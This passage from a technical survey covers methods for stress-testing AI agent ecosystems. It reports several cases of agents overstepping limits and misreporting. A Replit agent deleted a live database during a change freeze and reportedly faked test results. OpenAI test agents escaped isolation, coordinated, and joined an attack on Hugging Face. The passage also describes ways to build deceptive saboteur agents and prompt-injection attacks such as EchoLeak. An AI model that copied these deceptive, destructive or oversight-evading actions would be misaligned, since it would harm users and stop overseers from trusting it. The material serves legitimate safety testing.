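A tester can avoid much of the role-play by giving the agent a goal and a method. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes six uncooperative strategies from game theory and related research. The market examples in the table are invented.

| Strategy | What the agent does | Possible form in the invented market |
|---|---|---|
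| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share of a common resource | A purchasing agent orders all the paper in stock |
| Strategic deception | Makes promises it does not intend to keep | A supplier promises the same stock to two buyers |
| Threat | Threatens harm unless others give way | A supplier threatens to stop all deliveries unless it gets paid early |
| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers, even at its own expense | A supplier refuses all further orders from a buyer that paid late |
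| First-mover advantage | Acts early so that others must accept worse terms | A purchasing agent reserves every cheap delivery slot |
| Panic buying | Grabs supplies because it expects others to do so first | A purchasing agent doubles its orders at the first rumour of a shortage |

A language model writes five plans for the chosen strategy, each specifying a message and an amount to take for every turn. A verifier discards plans that break the rules or do not fit the strategy. A scorer then averages each remaining plan's marks for faithfulness to the strategy, expected gain, difficulty of detection and persuasiveness, and the plan with the highest average goes into the agent's persona prompt. After each turn, a refiner adapts the rest of the plan to what the other agents have said and done.

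Kulshreshtha and colleagues placed one such agent among four that shared a resource such as a fish stock. When all four ran on GPT-4.1-mini and cooperated, the resource lasted the full 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative agent, it always ran out early, after 5.2 rounds on average across the six strategies. GPT-5-mini groups preserved the resource in 20% of runs with an uncooperative agent. Some weaker models failed even without one. Groups of Mistral-7B agents used up the resource after one round in both cases.

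The planning steps greatly increased the damage. A single plan, without any selection, reduced a combined measure of the group's health to 51% of its normal level. Adding the scorer reduced it to 27%, and the full pipeline reduced it to 16%. Human annotators recognised the intended strategy in 29 of 30 sample runs, but they judged only whether it was present, which is a much weaker test than realism. Open aggression returned in the top-ranked greedy plan, in which the agent took 25 units a turn and announced that it did not care about tomorrow. The plan still received full marks for detectability, which was supposed to measure how hard a plan is to spot.

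Because the plan dictates how much to take, these results show what a saboteur can do to a small group but are weak evidence about whether a model would think of the sabotage itself. One agent in four is also a far larger share than the one in 26 in the invented market. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) applies the same idea to a larger population, in which 100 agents aim to talk 150 travellers in a simulated New York into passing advertising billboards.

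An agent given only a hostile objective may not pursue it for long. In an experiment on democratic decisions, ten agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds by direct vote, through elected representatives or by delegating their votes flexibly. Between 0% and 90% of the agents had instructions to shrink the group's resources while appearing reasonable. These saboteurs drifted towards cooperation, and the institutions broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the group. This could be because the institutions were robust or because the saboteurs made too little effort. Renewing the instructions every turn, as the refiner does, is one way to distinguish between these explanations.

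#### Changing the model instead of the prompt

With access to a model's internals, a tester can make the hostility more persistent. Jun and colleagues run the model twice for every word, once with the full profile and once with a version that leaves out the immoral fields. They then amplify the difference:

z = z₊ + α(z₊ − z₋),

where z₊ and z₋ are the model's scores for each possible next word with the full and the cleaned profile, and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the fidelity of immoral characters played by Qwen3-8B rose from 6.39 to 14.38. This roughly doubles the computation, and it requires a model that reveals its word scores.

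In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained a model to be antisocial and placed one copy among four ordinary agents sharing a fish stock. In one run, the antisocial agent, Luke, caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. He agreed to a limit of 10 tons, privately planned to catch 12, and then politely apologised for upsetting the balance. No group with such an agent lasted the full 12 months. However, models trained this way sometimes failed to answer in the format the simulation required.

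Testers also need to let a run continue long enough to see how the other agents respond, because differences between models may not appear in the first round. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) measured how far ordinary agents drifted towards the values of extremists in their group. After one round, ordinary agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved almost as far as those running on three other models. In later rounds, the Claude agents reversed about 70% of their shift, while agents running on some of the other models did not move back.

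### Difficult customers with unchanged tasks

Testing how an agent copes with awkward but honest customers does not require hostility. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) introduced StressSim for this purpose in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*. StressSim splits the simulated customer into a tracker that records which of the customer's goals remain open, a planner that decides what the customer should do next, and a generator that turns that decision into a message.

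Only the planner's instructions evolve. For each task, a language model writes several versions, and StressSim tries each one in a full conversation with the target agent. The best versions become parents, and the model rewrites them after reading what happened. The total budget is 20 conversations per task. Each one receives the score

R = −(S₁ + … + Sₘ)/m − 5(1 − C).

Sⱼ is 1 if the agent completed part j of the task and 0 if it did not. C is 1 if the conversation was valid, meaning that the customer provided all the necessary information, behaved naturally and consistently, did not obstruct or repeat itself excessively, and genuinely pursued the original goal. Valid conversations score between −1 and 0 and invalid ones −5 or less, so changing the task does not help the search unless the judge that determines C mistakes an invalid conversation for a valid one. Two human annotators agreed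 reasonably well with the judge on overall validity, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.68 and 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was weaker on whether the customer had provided all the necessary information, and the judge tended to be too strict on this criterion.

On 50 online retail tasks, the success rate in a single attempt fell from 59% to 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 48% to 33% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts fell proportionally more, from 32% to 10% for Gemini and from 30% to 11% for GPT, because even a modest loss of reliability compounds over repeated attempts. Both agents used low reasoning effort, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

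Instructions evolved against the two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a fixed collection of difficult customers will miss many weaknesses. But evolved instructions did not always work better than hand-written ones. On MultiWOZ, a set of tasks such as booking restaurants and trains, a hand-written customer who asks for unavailable services reduced the performance of all three agents tested more than StressSim did. Sharma and colleagues point out that this customer produced fewer valid conversations, but that is true for only two of the agents. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 98% of the customer's conversations were valid at the first attempt, and the chance of four successes fell to 16%, compared with 62% under StressSim.

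One published failure shows how hard it can be to distinguish a difficult customer from an unclear one. A customer books a restaurant for Sunday, then asks what time is available after 16:45 on Monday without saying that the question is about a train. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday. Many human assistants would also have misunderstood, but most would probably have checked before changing a confirmed booking.

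The most common tactic that evolved was to reveal a requirement late. In the invented market, a supplier could mention its minimum order only after agreeing on a price. StressSim has only been tested with one customer and one agent, so nobody knows whether such a supplier would disrupt the whole market or affect only its own buyers.

### Covering rare personas

A tester may not know which unusual traits matter, but asking a model for varied personas tends to produce agreeable, stereotypical ones. When Paglieri and colleagues simulated a car crash, personas generated with standard methods stayed polite and collaborative even though a distracted driver had badly damaged their car.

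A simulation that matches the real population will rarely include hostile or unusual agents. If one supplier in 200 deliberately bills twice, a realistic draw of five suppliers will include one in only about one run out of 40. Paglieri and colleagues therefore aim for coverage, meaning a set of personas spread across the whole range of possible traits, including rare ones. A tester who later needs realistic proportions can resample from this set.

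One method evolves the program that writes the personas, not the personas. The program first places 25 personas along two or three scales, such as trust in technology, and then expands each position into a full description. A language model answers a questionnaire as each persona, and six metrics measure how widely the answers spread across the possible range. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the best versions, improved the program over 500 iterations. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to a small model, but the finished program takes little compute to reuse for new subjects.

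The best program covered 82% of the range on ten questionnaires that the search had not used. Personas from a large dataset based on US demographics covered 73%, and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for maximum diversity covered 65%. Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people who had taken a standard personality test. The evolved personas covered 62.9% of the human range, compared with 54.1% for the next best method, and 98% of the evolved personas fell within the human range.

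Three judge models rated 93% to 99% of the evolved personas realistic. The main weakness is that the search rewarded varied answers to questionnaires. A persona can describe itself as ruthless on a five-point scale and still make the same fair offers as everyone else, and results from Lai and colleagues suggest that this would happen often. The evolved personas' reactions to the car crash did vary more, and some were angry, but Paglieri and colleagues say that how to measure such free behaviour is an open problem. A market simulation could partly avoid this problem because the simulator already records prices, promises and payments, and a search could reward variety in those instead.

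## Rebuilding real incidents as simulations

A language model may invent a scenario that no real agent would ever meet. Real incidents avoid this problem, and they often include a detail that few people would have thought of, such as a routine test that wipes a live database. They also come with someone's explanation of what went wrong, which researchers can check by running a simulation.

Public reports of an incident describe the damage and perhaps the command that caused it, but rarely the agent's instructions, the earlier conversation or the results its tools had returned. Whoever rebuilds the incident as a simulation has to invent these missing details.

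### Car crashes as a precedent

Researchers who test self-driving cars faced this problem earlier, with police reports. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt crashes from the US road safety regulator's database in three steps. First, GPT-4 extracts ten facts from the text, including the weather, the type of road, the number of lanes and each driver's actions. The prompts define each fact and add rules, such as not counting a turn as an action if the driver intended it but never made it.

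Next, a constraint solver (a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions) computes a path for each vehicle. Each car must start in the right lane, keep to the speed limit and reach the collision area at the same time as the others. Finally, the driving software under test takes control of one car while the others follow their computed paths.

The solver lets SoVAR replay a crash on other roads. A left turn copied onto a road twice as wide would end in the oncoming lane, so the solver computes a new path for the new width. SoVAR reproduced 93% of crashes at intersections, 82% on straight roads and 73% at T-junctions. Scenarios from 200 reports led to 25 collisions with Baidu's Apollo driving software, compared with four when the other traffic moved at random. Some of the 25 were not Apollo's fault, because other cars broke traffic rules.

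An accurate reconstruction depends on extracting the facts correctly. *AccidentSim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model that had seen a few worked examples, and compared it with SoVAR, with GPT-4 without SoVAR's prompts, and with AC3R, an older tool based on hand-written rules. The table shows how often each method extracted a fact correctly.

| Fact | AC3R | GPT-4 alone | SoVAR | AccidentSim |
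|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lanes | 71% | 76% | 93% | 98% |
| Speed limit | 83% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Type of location | 79% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Driving actions | 44% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| Type of crash | 12% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Number of participants | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for the three older methods are identical to those Guo and colleagues published, so Zhang and colleagues probably did not rerun them. The comparison is fair only if AccidentSim's reports were as difficult as those Guo and colleagues used. GPT-4 alone and SoVAR both scored lowest on driving actions, which reports often imply rather than state. For instance, "crossing the double yellow line" implies driving on the wrong side of the road.

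Small error rates on individual facts can also leave many reports with at least one mistake. If mistakes in the six facts were independent, SoVAR would get all six right in about 62% of reports and AccidentSim in about 79%.

When a report omits a fact, SoVAR inserts a default value, assuming that an investigator would have recorded anything important. This is reasonable for the weather but not for each car's position before the crash, which matters a great deal even though reports rarely give it precisely. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) uses a language model to infer these starting positions. It retrieves a map of the crash site and gives the model the nearby road segments, along with the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events. The model works backwards from the collision to a likely starting point for each car. A program then checks that the point is on a road and that the car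 faces the right way. If either check fails, the program returns the error to the model for another attempt.

TRACE accepts a reconstruction if the simulated crash occurs within five metres of the reported place, each car travels in the reported direction, and the point of impact on each car is at most two positions off on a clock face. The last test is lenient because five of the 12 positions pass, so impact points chosen at random would pass for both cars about 17% of the time. Of 100 reports, 52 became verified scenarios, 35 failed at the map stage, and 13 produced no collision. Nearly half of the map failures occurred because TRACE cannot yet handle bridges and tunnels. The checks show that a starting position is compatible with the crash, but other starting positions might be equally compatible.

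In a physical simulation, the starting positions and speeds determine most of what follows. An agent incident depends on a model's decision, which can differ between runs even when the input is identical. Replaying the agent's commands would only reproduce their effects, without testing whether the model would issue them again.

### A report as a causal claim

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, presented ROGUE-AI, a system that makes current models face the decision again. It treats a report as a causal claim with five parts: a task T, an environment E, a hazard H, an action a\* and a harm h. The hazard is the part of the environment that the report identifies as the cause. The claim is that an agent given the task takes the action, that the action causes the harm, and that this happens more often when the hazard is present. For a model M, the size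 of the effect is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

which is the harm rate with the hazard minus the harm rate without it. The "do" means that the experimenter puts the hazard in place or removes it, instead of waiting for it to occur. If a model caused the harm in eight of 15 sessions with the hazard and in one of 15 without it, the estimated effect would be 47 percentage points.

The second rate comes from a matched control, a copy of the simulation that lacks only the reported cause. The control is needed because some tasks lead to damage even without that cause. It keeps whatever makes the harmful action attractive. In the invented market, if the reported cause of duplicate orders were late confirmations, the control would deliver confirmations on time. If the reported cause were an order system that accepts repeats, the control would keep the delay but have the system reject repeated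 orders.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, even though the agent's user had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly made up test results and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible. This is one reason ROGUE-AI ignores what agents say about their own actions and has a program inspect the database after each session.

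In the replication, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application. The system prompt declares a freeze. A file in the project explains that testing and production share one database, and the test suite begins by recreating the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 production records. In the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

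A replication has to meet five validity conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | How the Replit replication meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm when the hazard is present | A deliberately reckless script wipes the records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | The same script leaves the records intact |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | A program compares their files, tools and prompts |
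| Natural path | An ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard | Developers often run tests to check a repair |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, neutral defaults fill the gaps, and nothing else is added | Each part of the claim corresponds to a sentence in the report |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference between the harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect on that model in that simulation. The other two conditions determine how relevant the simulation is to the original incident, and a language model has to judge part of this. The second condition is hard to establish fully, because a few reckless runs cannot rule out every possible behaviour.

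The models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna did no damage in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats. The researchers also tried two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both asked for permission because of the freeze.

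The simulated mistake is also more innocent than the reported one. Public accounts say Replit's agent ran destructive commands without authorisation, whereas the simulated agent runs a routine test without realising what it will do. The result is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but weaker evidence about what Replit's agent did.

### How often the harm recurred

Language models from three developers did most of the work in ROGUE-AI. They searched the web, compared each report with its most detailed source, wrote the simulations and reviewed one another's builds. They collected 253 reports and corrected 76 of the resulting records. Two conflicted with their sources. One was a story about an AI agent deleting a season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster's investigation attributed to human error. From this collection, the models built 108 replications of 96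 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, counting a replication as successful if at least one session was harmful. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek reproduced 57 (53%) in the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced another 23 without any changes, including an incident in which an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a wallet, which only the small Llama-3.1-8B repeated. A further 16 succeeded after the system diagnosed and repaired the simulation, for instance by allowing more turns or restoring a missing product detail.

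Repairing a simulation until it fails could make almost any report look true. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues allowed only changes consistent with the report and made the same changes to the controls. In five of the repaired replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of the sessions with the hazard but in none of 100 control sessions.

The harm rates are more informative than the 89%. Each of the five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. This suggests that, for testers, finding the right situation matters far more than which of these five models an agent runs on.

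Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections, in which text planted in a web page or message hijacks the agent. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary. Testing only with hostile personas would therefore miss most of the situations that have hurt people so far. Prompt injections also caused less harm than the replications without an attacker for all five models. Attackers still matter, however, because installing a malicious or altered tool caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than any other cause.

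A replication can also show what would have prevented the harm. In the replications where each model most often repeated the harm, the researchers added a note naming the hazard and its consequence after every tool result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%, so the improvement came from the warning's content rather than the interruption.

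It is less clear how much the results depend on which model fills the gaps. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions in its versions and 11 of 33 in the originals. But for only six of the 11 incidents did the two versions give the same result on whether the harm recurred, which is not much better than a coin toss. Each version had only about three sessions per incident, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the average over many rebuilt incidents is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

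### Few incidents involve many agents

Only eight of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication involved several agents. The largest occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated environments discovered one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had assigned them, and 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to the agents' records, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises.

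ROGUE-AI rebuilt only the first step, in which agents start to use the board. It ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which could not finish their task because another agent had a key they needed. One line of a configuration file listed the message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted a request there. When that line listed a read-only copy instead, none of the 70 agents posted. No agent passed on a key, because the agents that had the keys did not open the board.

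All 35 agents without a key read what others had posted, so their decisions were not independent. The experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups than of 140 separate agents, and measuring how much the outcome varies would require more groups.

Group failures may also be too rare to appear in the number of runs that sufficed for single agents. ROGUE-AI typically ran each replication 15 times, three times with each model. If confirmations are always late in the invented market, 15 runs have a 79% chance of showing at least one group failure when all 20 purchasing agents react identically, but only about a 4% chance when they decide independently.

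A matched control can mislead when a failure has several causes. Suppose the market fails only if confirmations are late and the order system also accepts repeated orders. Removing either cause prevents the failure, so a control without the delay would support a report attributing the failure to the delay, while a control that rejects repeated orders would support one attributing it to the order system. To see how the causes combine, a tester needs to run the simulation with both causes, with each one alone, and with neither.

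### What reports contain and what they should record

Incident catalogues contain only events that somebody noticed and chose to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry separates real harm from demonstrations. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out. Because such figures mostly reflect who publishes, Kumar and colleagues warn against using them to estimate failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

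The registry is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 agent tests, covers none of these because all its tests involve an attacker. The causes recorded in such a registry can also be used to assess scenarios that models generate.

The incidents on a list also depend on its criteria for inclusion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. An agent that wiped a database by running a routine test, unaware of the danger, would not qualify.

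Missing fields in the registry's records hinder the rebuilding of incidents more than missing incidents do. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether safeguards held, and no record establishes which tools the agent could use. This lack of detail affected ROGUE-AI. Seven of its 12 remaining failures involved destructive actions or cloud systems, and the reports on those seven gave the harmful command but little of what had led up to it.

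*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that incident reports include the exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, the tools with their versions and permissions, and activity logs with private information removed. It also recommends that developers keep the complete logs for investigators, including the model's written reasoning and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. Rebuilding an incident may also require access to the original model, which is a problem when developers withdraw old versions.

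Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices explained the outcome but not how Copilot had processed the email. ROGUE-AI later failed to reproduce EchoLeak, but missing information may not be the reason. In the final attempts, the model recognised the planted request as an attack and refused it.

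Rebuilding an incident in an agent ecosystem would require still more information. For the invented market, an investigator would need to know which model each of the 26 agents ran on, who could contact whom, and when each message was sent and received. Without both times, a confirmation that arrived late looks the same in the log as one the purchasing agent received promptly and ignored.

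## Turning a described scenario into simulator code

Before a simulator can run "payment confirmations arrive late", someone has to decide which confirmations are late, by how much and from which step, and write those decisions as code. Researchers who test self-driving cars divide this work into three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario lists the quantities that may vary and gives a range for each, such as a delay of 5 to 15 steps that begins between steps 10 and 20. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a delay of 8 steps that begins at step 12, and is ready to run.

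Language models can do most of the translation from a scenario description to parameter ranges, and a search program or a random draw can then pick the values. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from driving, where a scenario involves a few vehicles and a short list of manoeuvres. Translation is probably harder for agent ecosystems, because messages between agents can contain almost anything.

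### An intermediate form between report and code

*LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits the translation between two copies of GPT-4. The first reads a crash report and writes a short list of events: each vehicle's initial action, then the interactions between pairs of vehicles in order. It may use only a handful of verbs, such as "brake" and "swerve left". A program checks the format, including whether each interaction involves exactly two vehicles, and makes the model try again if the check fails. The second copy turns the list into function calls in a formal language, with blanks for lanes and speeds and a trigger that determines when each manoeuvre starts.

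The model also proposes ranges for the blanks, but less well. It might put one car at position 0 to 5 and another at 5 to 10 in the same lane, ignoring the length of the cars, so they collide as soon as the simulation starts. LeGEND therefore accepts a proposed range only if it is valid and more precise than a cautious default. It then puts the driving software under test in control of the most passive car in the crash and runs an evolutionary search for dangerous concrete values.

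LeGEND, which turns a crash report into a formal scenario in two stages, found 11 types of collision involving Baidu's Apollo software, using 20 reports and 1,400 simulations. When a single model wrote the formal scenario directly from the report, the same number of simulations found only two. Three of the researchers examined nine cases in which only the two-stage version had found a new type of collision. In seven of them, the direct translation had put manoeuvres in the wrong order, left one out or chosen ranges that did not match the report. In the other two, it had added unnecessary manoeuvres. A syntax check would not catch these errors of meaning.

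### Scenarios as probability distributions

*Scenic* (2018) introduced a programming language in which a scenario is a probability distribution. The programmer describes the objects in a scene and gives a distribution for anything uncertain, and each run draws one set of values. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) illustrates this with a program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, which could specify a distribution for the gaps between cars and choose the location at random from all the three-lane roads in a city. The programmer can also add constraints. If p is the distribution without them and C is the set of scenes that satisfy them, the program draws a scene s in C with probability

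P(s) = p(s) / p(C),

and never draws a scene outside C. A range only limits the possible values, whereas a distribution also fixes how often each one occurs.

Models initially wrote Scenic badly, partly because fewer than 30 public examples were available in 2024. To address this, *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) separates the reasoning from the coding. A model first plays three crash experts, who agree on the relevant objects, list what the crash report leaves out and propose distributions for the missing details. In one example, the model guessed that a cyclist's speed followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.

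The model then writes the program in parts, and the Scenic compiler checks each part. In one case, the model left out the quotation marks around the name of a truck, and the compiler reported an undefined name. ScenicNL put this error message into the next prompt along with examples of typical errors, and the model corrected the line. Once every part compiles, ScenicNL joins them and runs the whole program, because the compiler checks neither types nor references. It returns any further errors to the model in the same way.

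ScenicNL's programs were syntactically correct 90% of the time, compared with 0% to 26% for simpler ways of prompting. The simpler methods lacked both compiler feedback and the panel of experts, so the comparison does not show how much the repairs contributed. The models date from 2023, and current ones presumably need less help. People who knew Scenic rated how accurately the programs reflected the reports, and ScenicNL scored 4.1 out of 5. A method that simply retrieved similar example programs scored 3.9 even though only 1% of its programs were valid, so a program can apparently capture the right meaning and still not run.

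*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) avoids most syntax errors by using an ordinary program, rather than the model, to produce the Scenic code. GPT-4o mini reads the crash summary and sketch, then fills in a form with sections for the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rules broken. A second prompt instructs it to check each entry against the evidence. The program then inserts the entries into a prepared Scenic template and widens some single values into ranges, for example from 10 metres per second to between 8 and 12. In 50 cases, all the model's entries for weather and road matched a form completed by hand, as did 97% to 98% of those for vehicles and rules. However, the template covers only four road layouts.

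### How much the choice of model matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCASim*, compared how well three models translated descriptions of driving scenarios. Each model attempted six manoeuvres five times, with the same examples and instructions. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 80 points out of 100, DeepSeek-R1 74 and Qwen2.5-Plus 63. The procedure affected the score about as much as the choice of model. PCASim normally compares each translation with the original description and, from several attempts, chooses the one most similar to the rest. Without these steps, using only worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 65.

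These scores are a poor guide to whether a translation is faithful. A GPT model awarded them using a rubric that gives 25% of the marks for matching the description and 20% for code that runs. The rest are for qualities such as completeness, tidy code and detailed behaviour. A program that simulated the wrong scenario could lose all 25 marks for fidelity and still score 75, more than DeepSeek-R1's average.

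*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for agent ecosystems. It tests the construction of social simulations, most of which use language models to make the agents' decisions. The translating model combines 26 prepared operations, such as sending a message, transferring a resource or scheduling an event, instead of writing free-form code for the whole simulator. The table shows a judge model's scores, out of 100, for accuracy, code quality and plausibility on 193 tasks. Failed programs scored zero.

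| Translating model | Prepared operations | Free-form code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.1 | 28.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 53.6 | 36.0 |

The prepared operations raised the share of successful runs from 76.5% to 96.5%. Nearly all of these programs ran, so most of the marks they still lost must be due to faults other than failing to run. The judge's scores agreed closely with those of two human experts on a sample of 59 runs.

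The prepared operations helped weak models most when the request was short. For requests of 13 to 20 words, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22 out of 200 on a broader measure when writing free-form code, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 145. With the prepared operations, they scored 140 and 149. Scenario generators often produce ideas this short. However, the tasks were models of social processes rather than stress tests of deployed agents, and the researchers who built ABSClaw also built the benchmark.

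### Description formats for language-model agents

Driving simulation has an industry-standard scenario format, OpenSCENARIO, and *Scenic* (2020) defines mathematically what each Scenic program means. Formats for simulations of language-model agents are much less mature.

The oldest candidate for an intermediate form between description and code is ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), an established format for documenting agent-based models in prose. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. The system prompts the user for anything missing from a request, whereas ScenicNL would fill the gap with an assumed probability distribution. It then builds a graph in which each node is an action and each edge is an event that triggers the next action, and writes code for one node at a time. ODD makes a description more complete, but a simulator cannot run it directly.

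In Concordia, the library mentioned earlier that gives personas a past, a scenario is essentially a Python program containing passages of prose. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) defines an agent by its name, a function that receives observations and a function that returns an action as text. A "game master" then determines how that action changes the simulated world. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), which used Concordia to simulate laboratory experiments, each scene also specifies the place, the other characters and the events.

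A game master that runs on a language model can handle actions nobody expected, but it may resolve the same action differently in two runs. The newer design in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) builds the game master from interchangeable components, so a tester can give it stricter rules.

Concordia is usable now, but its scenarios are tied to one library. ABSClaw's operations are closer to a common language and leave a record of every change. However, they only appeared in November 2026. A tester today would probably have to design a form for the particular ecosystem, much as Safa and colleagues did for crashes.

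### Translating a market scenario, and checking the result

Suppose a generator proposes this scenario for the invented market: "a supplier's price feed goes stale during a rush of orders." A reasonable translation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents | 20 purchasing agents, 5 suppliers and 1 payment agent; supplier 3 is the cheapest at the start |
| Stale feed | Buyers see supplier 3's old price for 10 steps, starting between steps 5 and 24 |
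| Real price | Rises by 10% to 30% when the feed freezes; supplier 3 bills at the new price |
| Rush | Starts 0 to 9 steps after the freeze; each purchasing agent must place two orders |
| Failure criterion | More than a quarter of orders unpaid or duplicated at step 50 |

The original sentence does not mention a price rise, but a stale feed does harm only if the real price has changed. Buyers attracted by the old price receive bills that do not match their orders, and the payment agent may refuse to pay those bills. The run has 40 orders and fails if 11 remain unpaid.

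The simplest error is code that does not run. PCASim checks for this with Python's `compile()` function, which checks only syntax, so a script that sends orders to a non-existent supplier would pass. Running all 50 steps with simple scripted agents is a better check, and it takes very little compute because it needs no model calls. YuLan-OneSim also verifies that every action in its graph lies on a path from start to end, which would catch a restocking task that no event triggers.

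Code can also run without errors but simulate a different scenario from the one described. A model might let the feed freeze and the rush start at any step from 5 to 24, independently of each other. Each range looks sensible, but the code doesn't require the rush to start during the freeze, and this would happen in only 39% of runs. If the intended scenario caused a failure 60% of the time and the other runs all passed, the measured failure rate would be 23%.

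To catch this, a program can read the log of each run and confirm that the displayed price differed from the real one when the rush began. A person or a model from a different family could write this check, but they should work from the original sentence, because a check based on the generated code would probably repeat its mistake.

The third error is harder to notice because it determines the result in advance. Suppose the code stores supplier 3's price in a single variable, uses it for both the feed and the bills, and freezes it for ten steps. The displayed price stays fixed, as the scenario requires, but supplier 3 also bills at the old price. No bill can differ from the price on the order, so the stale feed cannot cause a failure, and the market appears robust to it.

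The opposite mistake is to write a scenario in which failure is certain. If the rush could start as late as step 49, most orders would still be unpaid at step 50 whatever the agents did. Some of Safa and colleagues' choices risk this mistake. When a crash report does not give the other vehicle's direction, their program treats it as oncoming because that is the riskiest arrangement. In one reconstruction, a brake failure forces a car into a junction. Each of their scenarios consistently produced the intended violations across 2,000 variations, which could mean that the driving software has a real weakness or that the violations were unavoidable.

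Two scripted sets of agents can test for both mistakes. In the reckless set, the buyers order everything from supplier 3 without checking, and the payment agent refuses every bill that does not match. In the careful set, the buyers confirm the price by message before ordering. The reckless agents should fail and the careful ones should pass. If both pass, the scenario probably cannot cause the failure, and if both fail, the failure may be unavoidable. ROGUE-AI's reckless scripts already test whether rebuilt incidents can cause the failure.

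The careful agents must use only the tools and messages available to the real ones, since otherwise their success would not show that the real agents could have avoided the failure. The tester should also repeat both tests across each full range, because a single draw with the rush at step 20 would not reveal that a rush at step 49 leaves no time to pay.

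## Lessons from language-model fuzzing of software

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. According to *APFuzz* (2026), the name goes back to a random-character generator that Miller and colleagues built to test Unix utilities. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input runs, known as code coverage. They keep any input that reaches new code and change it slightly to produce more inputs, so testers don't have to guess in advance where the fault is.

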